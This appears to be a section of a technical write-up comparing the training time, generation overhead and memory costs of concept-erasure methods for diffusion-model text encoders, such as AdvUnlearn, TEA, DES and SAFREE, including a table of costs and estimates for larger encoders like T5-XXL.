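Fast training helps most when choosing settings. Zhang and colleagues compare retain sets and ways of altering the prompt using six different encoders. At 21.8 hours each, these take about 131 hours to train, not counting the search over retain weights, while TEA could train six encoders in half a minute.

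Testing reduces the practical advantage of TEA's shorter training. Running UnlearnDiffAtk on all the nudity prompts takes 62 hours, nearly three times as long as AdvUnlearn's training. A developer who trains one encoder and tests it this thoroughly would need about 84 hours in total with AdvUnlearn and 62 with TEA.

### Training once and generating many times

AdvUnlearn, DES and TEA all change the encoder's weights without adding any computation, so images take as long to generate as before. Some rival methods need little or no training but slow down every image. Farashah and colleagues compared both costs:

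| Method | Training time | Generation time relative to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| SLD, SAFREE | none | about 1.5 times |
| GLoCE | about 120 s | about 1.2 times |
| SPM | about 1.2 h | about 1.05 times |
| UCE | about 2 s | unchanged |
| ESD | about 0.7 h | unchanged |
| AdvUnlearn | about 15 h | unchanged |
| DES | about 90 s | unchanged |
| TEA | about 5 s | unchanged |

SLD and SAFREE intervene each time the model generates an image. GLoCE and SPM add small modules to the denoiser.

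For a busy service, even AdvUnlearn's long training soon takes less time than a method that slows generation. If a method multiplies generation time by $s$, the time it adds equals a training time $T$ once the original model would have spent $T/(s-1)$ generating the same images. With $T=21.8$ hours and $s=1.5$, that is 43.6 hours on the same card, or about 31,000 images at five seconds each. For TEA, which trains for five seconds, it would be two images. AdvUnlearn also protects far better than SAFREE, with an average ASR of 1.38% on the fixed adversarial prompts, compared with SAFREE's 55.58%.

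Reusing a trained encoder can further reduce the training needed. The nudity encoder works about as well in Stable Diffusion 1.5 as in 1.4, so one training run protects both. Zhang and colleagues have also published trained encoders for nudity, style and objects on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, so people who want to erase one of those concepts needn't train anything.

Each new concept requires a new training run. A model can load only one version of its encoder at a time, so erasing two concepts together requires training one encoder on both. Farashah and colleagues did this with ten celebrities, but adding an eleventh would require further training. *UnHype* trains a second network that produces the weight changes for each concept. This takes about as long as the time it lists for AdvUnlearn, but one run can cover from one to 100 concepts. That is an advantage over training one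 encoder per concept for someone with a long and changing list.

### Larger encoders

CLIP's text encoder is small enough that memory is hardly a concern. In ordinary 32-bit precision, training with Adam stores four numbers of four bytes for each parameter: the weight, its gradient and two running averages. For 123 million parameters, this comes to

$$123\times10^{6}\times16\ \text{bytes}\approx2\ \text{GB}$$

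Training T5-XXL, one of the text encoders in Stable Diffusion 3.5, would take 16 GB of GPU memory per billion parameters, and the encoder has several billion. Three billion parameters would fill the 48 GB on an RTX A6000, before counting the denoiser or intermediate results. Using lower precision or training only a small part of the encoder would reduce the memory needed.

Farashah and colleagues trained all the encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on a single A100, but reduced the batch size from 32 pairs for the CLIP encoders to 8 for T5, so T5 needs about 64 updates instead of 16. They report no separate training time for this model, and the 5-second figure appears to be for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Even if the larger encoders made training 100 times slower, it would take about eight minutes.

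For AdvUnlearn, T5 would probably increase memory use more than training time, because the encoder runs once per prompt while the denoiser may run dozens of times for each training example. The attack search could also need more steps, because a one-token prefix for all three encoders would have $768+1{,}280+4{,}096=6{,}144$ numbers to adjust, eight times as many as in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each step would also run a much larger denoiser, so the full search could take days on a single GPU.
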